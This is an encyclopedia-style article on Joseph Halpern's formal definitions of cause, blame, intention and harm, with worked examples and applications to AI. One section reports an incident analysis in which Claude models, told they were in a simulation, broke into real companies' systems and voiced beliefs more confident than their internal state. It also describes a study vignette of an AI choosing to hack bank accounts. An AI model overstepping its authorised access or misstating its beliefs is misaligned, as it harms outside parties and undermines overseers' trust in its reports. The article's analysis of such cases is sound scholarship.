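# Joseph Halpern on formal causal models and AI safety

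## Halpern and his definition of a cause

Joseph Halpern (1953–2026) was an Israeli-American computer scientist at Cornell University who worked on the logic of knowledge, uncertainty and causation. From 2001 on, he and his co-authors used mathematical models to define what it means for one particular event to cause another, and later used the same kind of model to define responsibility, blame, intention and harm. Lawyers and philosophers had long argued over these notions without settling on exact definitions. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) argues that automated decision-making makes exact definitions more important, because an autonomous system lacks the informal understanding of harm that people rely on and needs a formal definition to guide its actions.

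Halpern received his doctorate in mathematics from Harvard in 1981, came to Cornell in 1996 and chaired its computer science department from 2010 to 2014. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences profile *Joseph Y. Halpern* credits him with bringing reasoning about knowledge into computing. He treated computing processes as actors that know facts, which became a standard way to prove that complex systems of many computers work correctly. The Cornell Daily Sun's obituary, *'A Renaissance Man'* (2026), repeats his description of himself as someone with "a Ph.D. in mathematics, who calls himself a computer scientist", lecturing to economists about a subject that mainly philosophers study. He died in Ithaca, New York, on 13 February 2026.

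Halpern's formal tie to AI safety dates from 2016, when he and his Cornell colleague Bart Selman became co-principal investigators of the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Stuart Russell led the center at Berkeley, with the aim of making AI systems act in line with human values. Open Philanthropy (2016), which supported the launch, listed both men on its grant page. Steele (2016), in *Teaching human values to artificial intelligences*, a Cornell news item, reports Halpern as saying that whoever makes a decision is usually uncertain about what will follow. His example was the trolley problem, in which a bystander can save five people from a runaway trolley by pushing a man onto the tracks. The uncertainty is about how many people would die and how badly the man would be hurt. With lots of data, Halpern said, "you can estimate the probabilities well". He ended by asking about AI and robots in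 general, "how should we prepare ourselves?", but did not offer an answer.

Halpern's work on causation deals with how to tell, once something has gone wrong, which event caused it. Good probabilities help a machine to choose, but they do not settle this question. He liked to introduce the problem with a car crash. In *Actual Causality*, the slides for a talk he gave in Paris in December 2025, a driver admits that it was pouring with rain and that he was drunk, but insists that the faulty brakes caused the accident, "so I'm suing GM". The court has to determine whether the brakes caused this crash, and statistics on rain, drink and bad brakes will not decide that, since all three were present that night. An accident investigator faces the same kind of question, as does a hospital after a patient's death. Philosophers call the particular event that caused a particular outcome its actual cause,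 as opposed to a general link such as the one between smoking and cancer.

### Causal models

Halpern's definition requires a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations showing how they depend on one another. Social scientists have used such equations since the 1920s, and Halpern adopted a version developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Factors outside the model determine the values of some variables, which are called exogenous. The rest are called endogenous, and each has its own equation. Only endogenous variables can be causes or effects.

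Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, the posted text of their 2005 journal article, explain the idea with a forest fire. Two arsonists drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest. The inside variable ML₁ is 1 if the first arsonist drops his match and 0 if he does not; ML₂ does the same for the second arsonist. A third inside variable, FB, is 1 if the forest burns down. One outside variable, U, stands for the arsonists' motives and state of mind. Its value has two digits, the first of which fixes ML₁ and the second ML₂. The story comes in two versions, which differ only in the equation for FB:

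- Either match suffices: FB = max(ML₁, ML₂), so that one dropped match is enough to make FB equal 1.
- The fire needs both matches: FB = min(ML₁, ML₂), so that a single match dies out before it consumes the forest.

The values of the outside variables make up the context. Here the context is U = 11, meaning that both men drop their matches. Halpern mostly considers models without feedback loops, in which the context and the equations together determine everything that happens. In both versions, U determines ML₁ and ML₂, which then give FB = 1.

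An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and ignores the equation that normally determines it, to find out what would have happened otherwise. The notation [ML₁ ← 0] means that the first arsonist does not drop his match, whatever his state of mind. Everything else runs as before, so the second match still falls, and the forest burns in the first version and survives in the second. An intervention on a variable can change its effects but not its causes. If a fire crew saves the forest, which amounts to setting FB to 0, both matches have still fallen. Halpern and Pearl compare the equals sign to an assignment in a programming language, where the right-hand side determines the left but not the reverse.

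Halpern and Pearl's definition starts from equations that contain general causal knowledge, for instance that a lit match can set a dry forest on fire, and uses them to find out what caused a particular fire. An obvious objection is that a definition of causation should not assume causal knowledge. Halpern and Pearl reply that they never set out to reduce causation to something non-causal. This reply will disappoint metaphysicians, but it seems good enough for a court, because the parties to a lawsuit rarely dispute that matches start fires.

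### Where the but-for test fails

A but-for cause is an event without which the outcome would not have happened. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes the but-for test as perhaps the most widely used test for actual causes in tort cases, which are suits over civil wrongs. In a causal model, the test takes a single intervention, which changes the suspected cause. The model's equations then determine whether the outcome changes too.

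If the forest needs two matches to burn, each arsonist passes the but-for test and counts as a cause. But if either match is enough, neither arsonist passes, because the other's match would have burned the forest anyway. A court that used only this test would find that neither man caused the fire, even though both confessed to arson.

Preemption, in which one event brings about an outcome that a second event would otherwise have brought about, is harder still. In the stock example, from the philosopher David Lewis, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, but Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so her throw is not a but-for cause. Yet almost everyone would call her throw, and not Billy's, the cause. Real cases can have the same structure. Halpern and Pearl cite the legal scholar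 Richard Wright's example of two fires advancing on a house. If fire A burns the house down, many juries will blame fire A, even though fire B would certainly have destroyed the house soon after.

If we suppose that Billy never threw, whether the bottle breaks depends on Suzy, so she counts as a cause. But by the same reasoning, Billy also counts as a cause if we suppose that Suzy never threw. The difficulty is finding a rule that allows only the right suppositions.

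### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

The rule that Halpern settled on is to suppose nothing about the other variables that was not in fact the case. One may hold some of them at the values they actually had while changing the suspected cause, but one may not give them new values. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, puts this into three conditions. In the notation, M is the causal model, u the context and φ the outcome. X stands for one or more inside variables and x for their actual values. The sign ⊨ means that what follows it is true in that model and context, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if:

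- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. The suspected cause and the outcome both happened.
- AC2: There is a set W of inside variables, with actual values w, and some other value x′ for X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. If one changes X while holding the variables in W at their actual values, the outcome does not happen.
- AC3: X is minimal. No smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC3 excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, if dropping a match caused the fire, then so did dropping a match and sneezing. AC2 is the central condition. When W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also a cause under the new definition. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) summarize the general case as requiring the suspected event to be a but-for cause of the outcome, conditional on some fact that is true.

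To apply this to the bottle one needs a model that records why people blame Suzy. Let ST and BT be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, and BS be 1 if the bottle shatters. With these three variables alone, the model has exactly the structure of the fire in which either match suffices, and nothing in it distinguishes the two children. Halpern therefore adds SH, which is 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle, and BH, which is 1 if Billy's rock hits it while it is still intact. The context makes both children throw. The remaining equations are:

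- SH = ST. Suzy's rock hits if she throws.
- BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0. Billy's rock hits if he throws and hers has not already hit.
- BS = max(SH, BH). The bottle shatters if either rock hits it.

| Variable | What happened | Suzy does not throw | Suzy does not throw, BH held at 0 | Billy does not throw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST (Suzy throws) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BT (Billy throws) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
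| SH (Suzy's rock hits) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BH (Billy's rock hits) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| BS (bottle shatters) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suzy's throw is an actual cause of the bottle shattering because it meets all three conditions. AC1 holds because she threw and the bottle shattered. If one sets only ST to 0, SH becomes 0, but Billy's rock then hits the intact bottle, so BH becomes 1 and the bottle still shatters. Her throw therefore fails the but-for test. However, Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle, and AC2 permits one to hold that fact fixed. If W contains only BH, held at its actual value of 0, and ST is set to 0, neither rock hits and the bottle stays whole, so AC2 holds. AC3 holds because Suzy's throw is a single event, so no smaller part of it could satisfy the other conditions.

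Billy's throw fails AC2. With BT set to 0, the bottle would survive only if SH were also 0, but variables can be held fixed only at their actual values, and SH is actually 1 because Suzy's rock hit. No choice of variables to hold fixed changes this. Billy's throw also can't be part of a joint cause with Suzy's, because hers satisfies AC2 alone and AC3 therefore excludes his.

The definition gives a different result when either arsonist's match is enough to burn the forest. Removing one match while holding the other at its actual value, dropped, does not save the forest. Only changing both does. The cause is therefore the pair of events, ML₁ = 1 ∧ ML₂ = 1, and Halpern calls each match part of a cause. He conceded in his Paris slides that this seems at odds with ordinary speech, in which each arsonist caused the fire, and suggested that what people usually call a cause is often part of a cause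 in his sense. The difference matters little in practice, because the definition still counts each arsonist's match as part of a cause and distinguishes this fire from one that needed both matches, where each match mattered more.

Halpern and Pass use an example about loans to defend holding some facts fixed while changing others, which may look like a device invented for the bottle example. Suppose that an applicant's gender affects a lender's decision both through salary and through the lender's prejudice about how reliably men and women repay. Someone who thinks it legitimate to consider salary but not prejudice will want to trace the effect of gender through salary alone, which means holding perceived reliability at its actual value and varying gender. The same operation shows that Suzy's throw is a cause, although the loan example does not involve preemption.

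This is Halpern's third version of the definition. The first, which he and Pearl published in 2001, let one set other variables to values they never had, such as Billy not throwing, and relied on an intricate extra condition to keep Billy's throw from counting as a cause. Hopkins and Pearl then found a case in which loading a gun that nobody fired counted as a cause of a prisoner's death from another man's shot, and Halpern and Pearl tightened the condition in 2005. After further counterexamples, Halpern dropped the condition in 2015 and allowed other variables to be held only at their actual values. He favoured this version in his book *Actual Causality* (2016).

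The change also made causes easier to compute, but the problem remains hard. A computer can check AC2 quickly when given a proposed set W and an alternative value for X, but finding a suitable W may mean searching through a great many combinations. Halpern proved that the problem is NP-complete even for single-event causes, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. The search is easy for an example with a bottle and two rocks, but the computing applications he had in mind, such as tracing a network failure, can involve hundreds of variables.

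Halpern did not believe anyone could prove a definition of causation to be the right one, and hoped only to show that his was useful. One of his own examples shows where it may fall short. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a but-for cause. If 50 kilograms is enough, the two together are the cause and each is part of it. But if the threshold is 80 kilograms, A alone is the cause, and B is not even part of one. Halpern observed that in law one would typically want to count B as a contributor. He was unsure what the right answer was, and thought the case called for a measure of blame that takes into account what B knew about how much others were dumping.

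## Responsibility, blame and intention for machines that decide

Halpern thought that machines, too, would need a measure of blame that accounts for what an agent knew. In *Moral Responsibility, Blameworthiness, and Intention*, a lecture in a series on the ethics of AI, Halpern (2017) argued that autonomous agents will have to make moral judgments and that informal rules are a poor basis for those judgments. His example was a proposed German code under which a driverless car must always choose damage to property over injury to people. Brown reports in *Germany Outlines Three Laws of Robotics for Self-Driving Cars* that the transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, called this priority clear.

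The rule leaves out probability. Taken literally, it requires a car to drive into a row of parked vehicles to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of bruising a pedestrian. The guidelines that a German ethics commission published in 2017 are narrower. According to Insurance Journal (2017), the priority applies when an accident is unavoidable, and the wording quoted by the legal publisher Mondaq requires a car to accept damage to property or animals "in a conflict" if this can prevent personal injury. That excludes the most extreme cases, but a programmer still has to decide how probable an injury must be before a situation counts as a conflict.

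### Degrees of responsibility

Under Halpern's definition, an event either is or is not a cause of an outcome. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, added degrees of responsibility. A cause has degree 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that must change before the outcome depends on that cause. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0.

If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six supporters has degree of responsibility 1 because each could have reversed the result alone. If the vote is 11–0, five other votes must change before a single vote becomes decisive, so k is 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. Similarly, each arsonist has degree 1 if the fire needs both matches, and 1/2 if either match is enough. This count relies on the first, more permissive version of the Halpern-Pearl definition because it includes hypothetical votes.

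The scale assumes that all the facts are known. To allow for ignorance, Chockler and Halpern defined an agent's degree of blame as the agent's expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent believed before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and alternative actions. They accepted that Truman was partly to blame, in their sense, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but deciding whether he acted wrongly would also require asking what else he could have done.

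### Blameworthiness

Alternatives are central to the later notion of blameworthiness, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, introduced. Max Kleiman-Weiner was then a cognitive scientist at MIT. Their measure looks forward from the moment of decision, which makes it more useful to a machine choosing what to do than a definition of cause, which applies only after the event. Let a be the action taken, a′ an alternative, φ the outcome and c the expected cost of an action to the agent. Then:

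- δ(a, a′, φ) = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′)). This is how much less likely the outcome would have been under the alternative.
- db(a, a′, φ) = δ(a, a′, φ) × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N. This reduces the figure if the alternative would have cost more.

The degree of blameworthiness of a for φ is the largest value of db over all the alternatives. Whoever makes the judgment chooses N, which must be greater than the cost of any available action. The larger N is, the less cost counts as an excuse. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Here δ is 1, but if N is 100 and dying costs Bob 95 more than doing nothing, his degree of blameworthiness is only 0.05.

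Blame and blameworthiness can differ. A voter who was certain that the vote would be 11–0 has degree of blame 1/6 for the result but blameworthiness 0, because voting the other way would not have changed either side's chance of winning.

Now suppose that one match is enough to burn the forest with probability 0.9 and that otherwise it takes two. Each arsonist thinks that the other will drop a match with probability 0.9, independently of how dry the forest is. Ignoring costs, the calculation for either man is:

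- If he drops his match, the forest burns if one match is enough (0.9), or if it takes two and the other man drops his as well (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09). The total is 0.99.
- If he does not, the forest burns only if one match is enough and the other man drops his (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81).

Each arsonist therefore has blameworthiness 0.99 − 0.81 = 0.18. The pair, treated as a single agent, has blameworthiness 1, since the forest is certain to burn if both drop their matches and certain to survive if neither does.

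The gap between individual and group blameworthiness grows with the number of agents. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, describe 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so each does too. Each then has blameworthiness close to 0, although together they caused the fish to die out. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore assess the group first, by how much it could have lowered the probability of the outcome by coordinating and how burdensome that would have been. The group is very blameworthy if the fishermen could easily have agreed on fines, but only slightly blameworthy if they share no language.

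They then divide the group's blameworthiness by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Each member's share is the average amount by which his joining raises the group's blameworthiness, taken over every order in which the members could join one at a time. If both arsonists were set on dropping their matches and could have agreed at no cost to stop, each gets 0.5. The shares also depend on what it would have cost each person to act differently. In one example, a seven-member committee votes down a good bill. A member's blameworthiness is about 0.073 if changing her vote would have cost her 2,000 units, and 0.120 if it would have cost her 500.

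### Whose beliefs count

All these figures depend on whose probabilities are used. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug that he sincerely believes has no harmful side effects. A patient with a heart condition takes it and dies. The doctor's blameworthiness is about 0 if it is calculated from his own beliefs. But he had received literature warning of this danger and was too lazy to read it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities he should have had, and they treat a driver who thinks he is safe after several beers the same way. The formula works with either set of beliefs, so the choice between them is moral or legal.

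The same choice arises with AI models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Halpern died before Anthropic disclosed the incidents, so this report, not Halpern, applies his definitions to them.

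The most worrying of the models wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. If that is taken as its belief, its blameworthiness for harm to real third parties is close to 0, since nobody real is harmed in a simulation. Anthropic at first took a similar view and called the incidents closer to operational failures. It later concluded that its models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of that model the same evidence, one piece at a time and without the preceding context, they were much more likely to read it as coming from a real system. Like the literature the doctor should have read, their readings give some idea of what the model should have believed. By that standard its blameworthiness is substantial, since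 it could have stopped and the only loss would have been an unfinished exercise.

Another of the models recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. Its blameworthiness for entering a real company's system is high even by its own beliefs. Its blameworthiness for entering without permission is low by those beliefs, but perhaps not by the beliefs it should have had, since it hardly ever questioned its assumption.

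A model's own beliefs are also hard to establish. Anthropic examined the first model's internal workings and found weak evidence that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. The people involved need judging too. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended, so whoever was in charge of the connection could have prevented them, probably with little effort. Blaming the testers does not make the models less blameworthy, because individual degrees of blameworthiness need not add up to 1.

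### Intention

Blameworthiness does not depend on what an agent was trying to do. In the version of the trolley problem that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use, a bystander can pull a lever to divert the trolley from five people to a side track, where it will kill one man. If he pulls it, his blameworthiness for that man's death is 1, ignoring costs, because the man would certainly have lived otherwise. Most people still think pulling the lever is reasonable, and one explanation is that the bystander does not intend the death.

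The test for intention assumes that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the best average result by his own values and beliefs. To apply it, one fixes an outcome at the value that the chosen action gives it and checks whether some other action would then have been at least as good for him. If so, that outcome was his reason for acting. If the five were going to survive anyway, the bystander would do better to leave the lever alone, because that would also spare the one man. He therefore intended to save the five. But he did not intend the man's death, because he would still pull the lever to save the five if the man were going to die anyway.

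Some actions have more than one purpose. A murderer who plants a bomb to kill two people might still plant it if one of them were sure to die anyway. The definition therefore allows several outcomes to be fixed together, but only the smallest set that removes the reason to act, so that side effects don't count as intended. In another version of the trolley problem, the side track loops back to the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. The bystander in this version does intend to hit him, because the collision saves the five. Whether the bystander also intends the man's death depends on whether the causal model treats the collision and the death as separate variables.

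In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) found a fault in how Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition identifies the particular result an agent intends. Once the definition has established which variable the agent wants to affect, it takes the intended result to be the best one the agent thinks possible. Ward and colleagues imagine a system that recommends videos to maximise viewing time, and does best when the user happens to fall asleep with the app running. Under the 2018 definition, the system intends only this result, which it cannot influence. Ward and colleagues' own definition counts only outcomes that the agent believes it can affect.

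Ward and colleagues also proposed a test that needs no knowledge of an agent's values. The tester guarantees the outcome and sees whether the agent behaves differently. They tried it on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. When a user asked whether someone with a suspected heart attack should chew aspirin, GPT-4 urged the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 answered the question, so by this test it had intended to get the user an ambulance. The test can give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated a set of dangerous instructions, but refused when the user claimed to know already how to carry them out. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user.

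In the 2026 incidents, the models broke into the systems as a means of completing the exercise, so they intended the break-ins in the same sense that the bystander on the loop intends the collision. The harm to outsiders looks like a side effect, since Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task. Anthropic described the models' conduct as reckless, a word whose ordinary meaning is close to being highly blameworthy for harm the agent did not intend.

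Halpern said in his slides that definitions like these do not solve the problem of value alignment, making the aims of AI systems fit human values. They can't solve it because someone has to supply the probabilities, utilities, costs and value for N that they need. But they help show what people disagree about. Two people who differ over Bob may agree that he could have saved Tom but choose different values of N. If they differ over the doctor, they may disagree about what he ought to have read. Engineers and regulators could argue about either point directly, which is harder when the only question is whether a machine behaved ethically.

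### Beckers's rival definition

Sander Beckers, a philosopher who worked with Halpern on harm, thinks that a definition of responsibility built on this kind of blameworthiness would excuse people too easily. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner never defined moral responsibility outright, and Beckers assembled the definition he attacks from their paper. It requires that the action was an actual cause of the outcome and that the agent believed some other action would have made the outcome less likely. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) imagines two assassins who shoot at the same victim. The first bullet kills him, and he falls before the second can hit. If each assassin was certain that the other would shoot, neither believed he could make the death less likely. Both then have blameworthiness 0 and neither is responsible under the definition, which Beckers calls unacceptable.

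Under his own definition, an agent is responsible for an outcome if two conditions hold:

- The agent's action caused it. Beckers uses a different definition of causation, on which a cause is a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect, and some alternative action would not have led to the effect by the same route.
- The agent believed that some other action would have made the outcome less likely or, failing that, would have left it equally likely while being less likely to cause it.

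The first assassin is now responsible, because he could have held his fire and so avoided causing the death. The second is not responsible for the death because his bullet missed, though Beckers still considers his act blameworthy. Beckers puts the probability of the outcome first because an agent who cared only about not causing it could behave terribly. In one of his examples, a man can flip a switch that raises the chance of an explosion from 0.6 to 1 but lowers the chance that his own choice caused it from 0.6 to 0.4.

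Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had already defended a blameworthiness of 0 for an agent who is certain that the outcome will happen whatever he does. They find it reasonable, for example, that a man who votes for a candidate has blameworthiness 0 for the result if the army is sure to install that candidate anyway. They add that nobody can be completely certain, and that any doubt makes the figure positive. This only partly answers Beckers's objection, because an assassin who is 99 per cent sure that his colleague will kill the victim still gets a figure of about 0.01. Friedenberg and Halpern's treatment of groups answers it better. Two assassins who could easily have called off the killing have blameworthiness 1 as a pair, and 0.5 each. But if they could not communicate, the pair has little blameworthiness to divide, so the objection still applies.

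The disagreement would affect how a machine behaves. Suppose a machine is certain that some harm will happen whatever it does. If its designers have told it only to minimise its own blameworthiness, it has no reason to avoid taking part in the harm. Under Beckers's definition it does have a reason, provided that staying out does not make the harm more likely. His definition seems better for systems that run as many copies, because each copy could reason that another will do the damage anyway.

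Beckers also objects to the modified Halpern-Pearl definition of cause. In his example, a gang leader orders the members to join him in shooting a victim, and any one shot would have been enough to kill. In the simplest model, only the leader's action is a cause of the death, so the followers who obeyed him are not responsible. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could accept this objection, since they say another counterfactual definition of cause could replace theirs without affecting their other definitions.

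### How people assign cause and blame

Friedenberg and Halpern meant their definitions to describe how people assign blame and also to guide them in doing so, and they planned experiments to test whether the definitions did describe it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, have since studied how people judge cases that involve AI. They ran five online experiments with British and American participants, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Participants read a story in which a user and an AI system both played a part in a theft from hacked bank accounts. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated how far the user and the AI had each caused the loss, how much each was to blame and how well each could have foreseen it. They also estimated how likely the loss would have been without the user, and how likely without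 the AI.

In the first experiment the user merely asked the AI to make money and the AI chose to hack the accounts. Participants gave the AI an average of 80 for causing the loss and the user 42. The second experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself, and the third swapped the roles of human and AI:

| Story | Cause: who gave the instruction | Cause: who did the hacking | Blame: who gave the instruction | Blame: who did the hacking |
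|---|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking, AI does it | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 56 | 84 | 57 | 87 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 27 | 93 | 26 | 94 |

When the instruction was to hack, participants blamed the human more, whether the human gave the order or carried it out. When the instruction was only to make money, they put more blame on whoever decided to hack. The causal ratings did not differ significantly when the AI also chose the goal of getting money, as part of a plan to gain influence.

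The first row of the table is hard to explain with any measure based only on changes in probability. Participants thought the loss would have been about equally unlikely without the user or without the AI, yet they blamed the user far more. Beliefs may explain part of the gap, since participants also thought the user was better able to foresee the loss (81 against 52). Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI following instructions as having little autonomy, whereas a human can refuse. Halpern's formula could represent this only indirectly, through each agent's alternatives and their costs.

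The fourth experiment added a developer who had either ignored safety test results or failed to run the tests. Participants rated the developer as a major cause in both cases. Adding the developer lowered ratings of the user, especially when the user had only asked for money, but hardly changed ratings of the AI. In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, the user's causal rating was 25, compared with 51 when the AI was a single system. The user had done the same thing in both versions, so a court or jury's view of a user's part may depend on whether the machine is described as one system or several. All five experiments used variations on one fictional crime, and people may judge a medical error or a car crash differently.

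## Defining harm for machines and regulators

People usually blame an agent for an outcome only if it harmed someone, so a machine that weighs blame must also be able to identify harm. Beckers and colleagues argue that machines need a formal definition of harm because they lack people's informal grasp of it. They also appeal to the law. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, for instance when it classed AI systems as high-risk if they were likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Beckers and colleagues add that the Commission recognised the need to define the word, but the sentence they quote shows only that stakeholders had asked for a definition.

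The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, did not give the stakeholders a definition of harm. Its *Article 3* defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and its preamble lists types of harm, including physical, psychological, societal and economic harm. The Act also defines a serious incident by listing outcomes, among them death and serious harm to health, property or the environment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, but the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* has the same definition of risk.

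The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices take the same approach. The Act bans AI systems that manipulate people in ways that cause them significant harm, or are reasonably likely to. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, significant harm under the guidelines includes physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. The guidelines are not binding (Pingen, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, 2025).

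European legislators evidently thought they could manage without a definition of harm, so the number of times their draft uses the word is weak evidence that the law needs one. A list of the kinds of loss that matter leaves open what to compare the victim's situation with and whether the AI system caused the loss, but judges can work that out case by case. A machine that has to act within seconds cannot wait for a judge, so the argument for a definition is stronger for machines than for legislation.

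### Harm and strict harm

Beckers and colleagues start with a causal model and add a variable O for the outcome. Each outcome o has a utility v(o), which measures how good it is for the person on a scale from 0 to 1. The model also has a default utility d, the level of well-being that whoever builds the model judges the person is entitled to expect.

Their definition compares what happened with a particular alternative. They count X = x rather than X = x′ as the cause of O = o rather than O = o′ if Halpern's conditions for a cause hold and changing X to x′, while perhaps holding other variables at their actual values, produces o′. An action X = x then harms a person, in model M and context u, if some alternative x′ satisfies two conditions:

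- H1: v(o) < d. The actual outcome is worse than the default.
- H2: For some outcome o′, X = x rather than X = x′ causes O = o rather than O = o′, and v(o) < v(o′). The action caused this outcome instead of a better one.

The action strictly harms the person if the same alternative also satisfies a third:

- H3: v(o) ≤ v(o″), where (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′](O = o″). The actual outcome is no better than the one the alternative would really have led to.

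H2 is close to a definition that the philosopher Thomas Bontly proposed in 2016, and H1 is the main addition. H3 matters only occasionally. H2 allows facts to be held fixed, so o′ may be an outcome that the alternative would not have produced by itself, whereas H3 holds nothing fixed. The two kinds of harm can differ only if o′ and o″ are different outcomes, which requires at least three possible outcomes.

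### The autonomous car

In Beckers and colleagues' main example, an autonomous car on a highway detects a stationary car that it will hit in 8 seconds. The system's standard allows a driver 10 seconds to take control, so the car steers into the safety fence without alerting Bob, who is at the wheel. Bob is injured, though less badly than he would have been in a collision. He says that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved around the obstacle and escaped unhurt.

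No injury has utility 1, hitting the fence 0.5 and hitting the stationary car 0. The default is 1, on the assumption that Bob is entitled to arrive uninjured. Let C be 1 if there is a stationary car in the way, F be 1 if the system steers into the fence, FH be 1 if the car hits the fence and CH be 1 if it hits the stationary car. The equations are:

- F = C. The system steers into the fence if there is a stationary car in the way.
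- FH = F. The car hits the fence if the system steers into it.
- CH = 1 if C = 1 and FH = 0. The car hits the stationary car unless it hits the fence first.
- O = 0.5 if FH = 1, O = 0 if CH = 1, and O = 1 if the car hits neither.

The last column of the table applies if Bob is right about his driving, and it adds his preferred option, F = 2, in which the system alerts him.

| Variable | What happened | No steering, CH held at 0 | No steering, nothing held fixed | System alerts Bob |
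|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (stationary car) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F (system's action) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| FH (hits the fence) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CH (hits the car) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| O (Bob's utility) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the system can only steer into the fence or do nothing. H1 holds because 0.5 is less than the default of 1. H2 holds because, if we keep fixed the fact that the car did not hit the stationary car and set F to 0, Bob is uninjured, so steering into the fence caused an outcome of 0.5 rather than 1. The system therefore harmed Bob. H3 fails, however, because doing nothing would actually have led to the collision, and 0.5 is better than 0. The harm is therefore not strict, and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified. Doing nothing would have strictly harmed Bob.

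If alerting Bob is a third option, H1 and H2 still hold, and H3 now holds too, because the alert would have led to an outcome of 1. Steering into the fence therefore strictly harmed him.

Beckers and colleagues do not say who is right, but the definition separates two questions that the parties could otherwise confuse. An engineer can test the first, whether Bob could have reacted in under 8 seconds and swerved safely through oncoming traffic. The second, whether the manufacturer should have given the system the option of alerting him, concerns the manufacturer's duties. Those duties matter more if manufacturers rather than drivers are responsible when self-driving cars crash, as the British law commissions have recommended.

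### The comparative account and Bradley's objection

Philosophers more often use a simpler definition, the counterfactual comparative account, under which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. Its great advantage is that nobody has to choose a default. It also resembles how medical trials measure side effects, by comparing patients who got the drug with patients who did not. In Bob's case it gives the same results as strict harm, whichever options the system has.

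The comparative account is too broad because it counts every failure to help as harm. In a standard example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on this account Batman harmed him. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, H2 holds but H1 fails, because Robin had no reason to expect the clubs and so the default is not having them. If Batman were a professional golfer who had bought Robin, his caddy, a new set every season, the default would be getting the clubs, and Batman would have harmed him.

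Tipping works the same way. American waiters depend on tips and almost always get them, so a customer who leaves nothing harms the waiter. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, leaving nothing does no harm. The causal structure and the utilities can be identical in the two countries, so only the default can explain the difference.

The comparative account also fails in cases of preemption. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that must decide whether to bomb a camp that may hold either refugees or the rebels who are about to massacre them. The drone bombs the camp and kills the refugees. Since the rebels would have killed them anyway, the comparative account implies that the drone did not harm them. Halpern's definition of a cause avoids this result, as it did for Suzy's rock.

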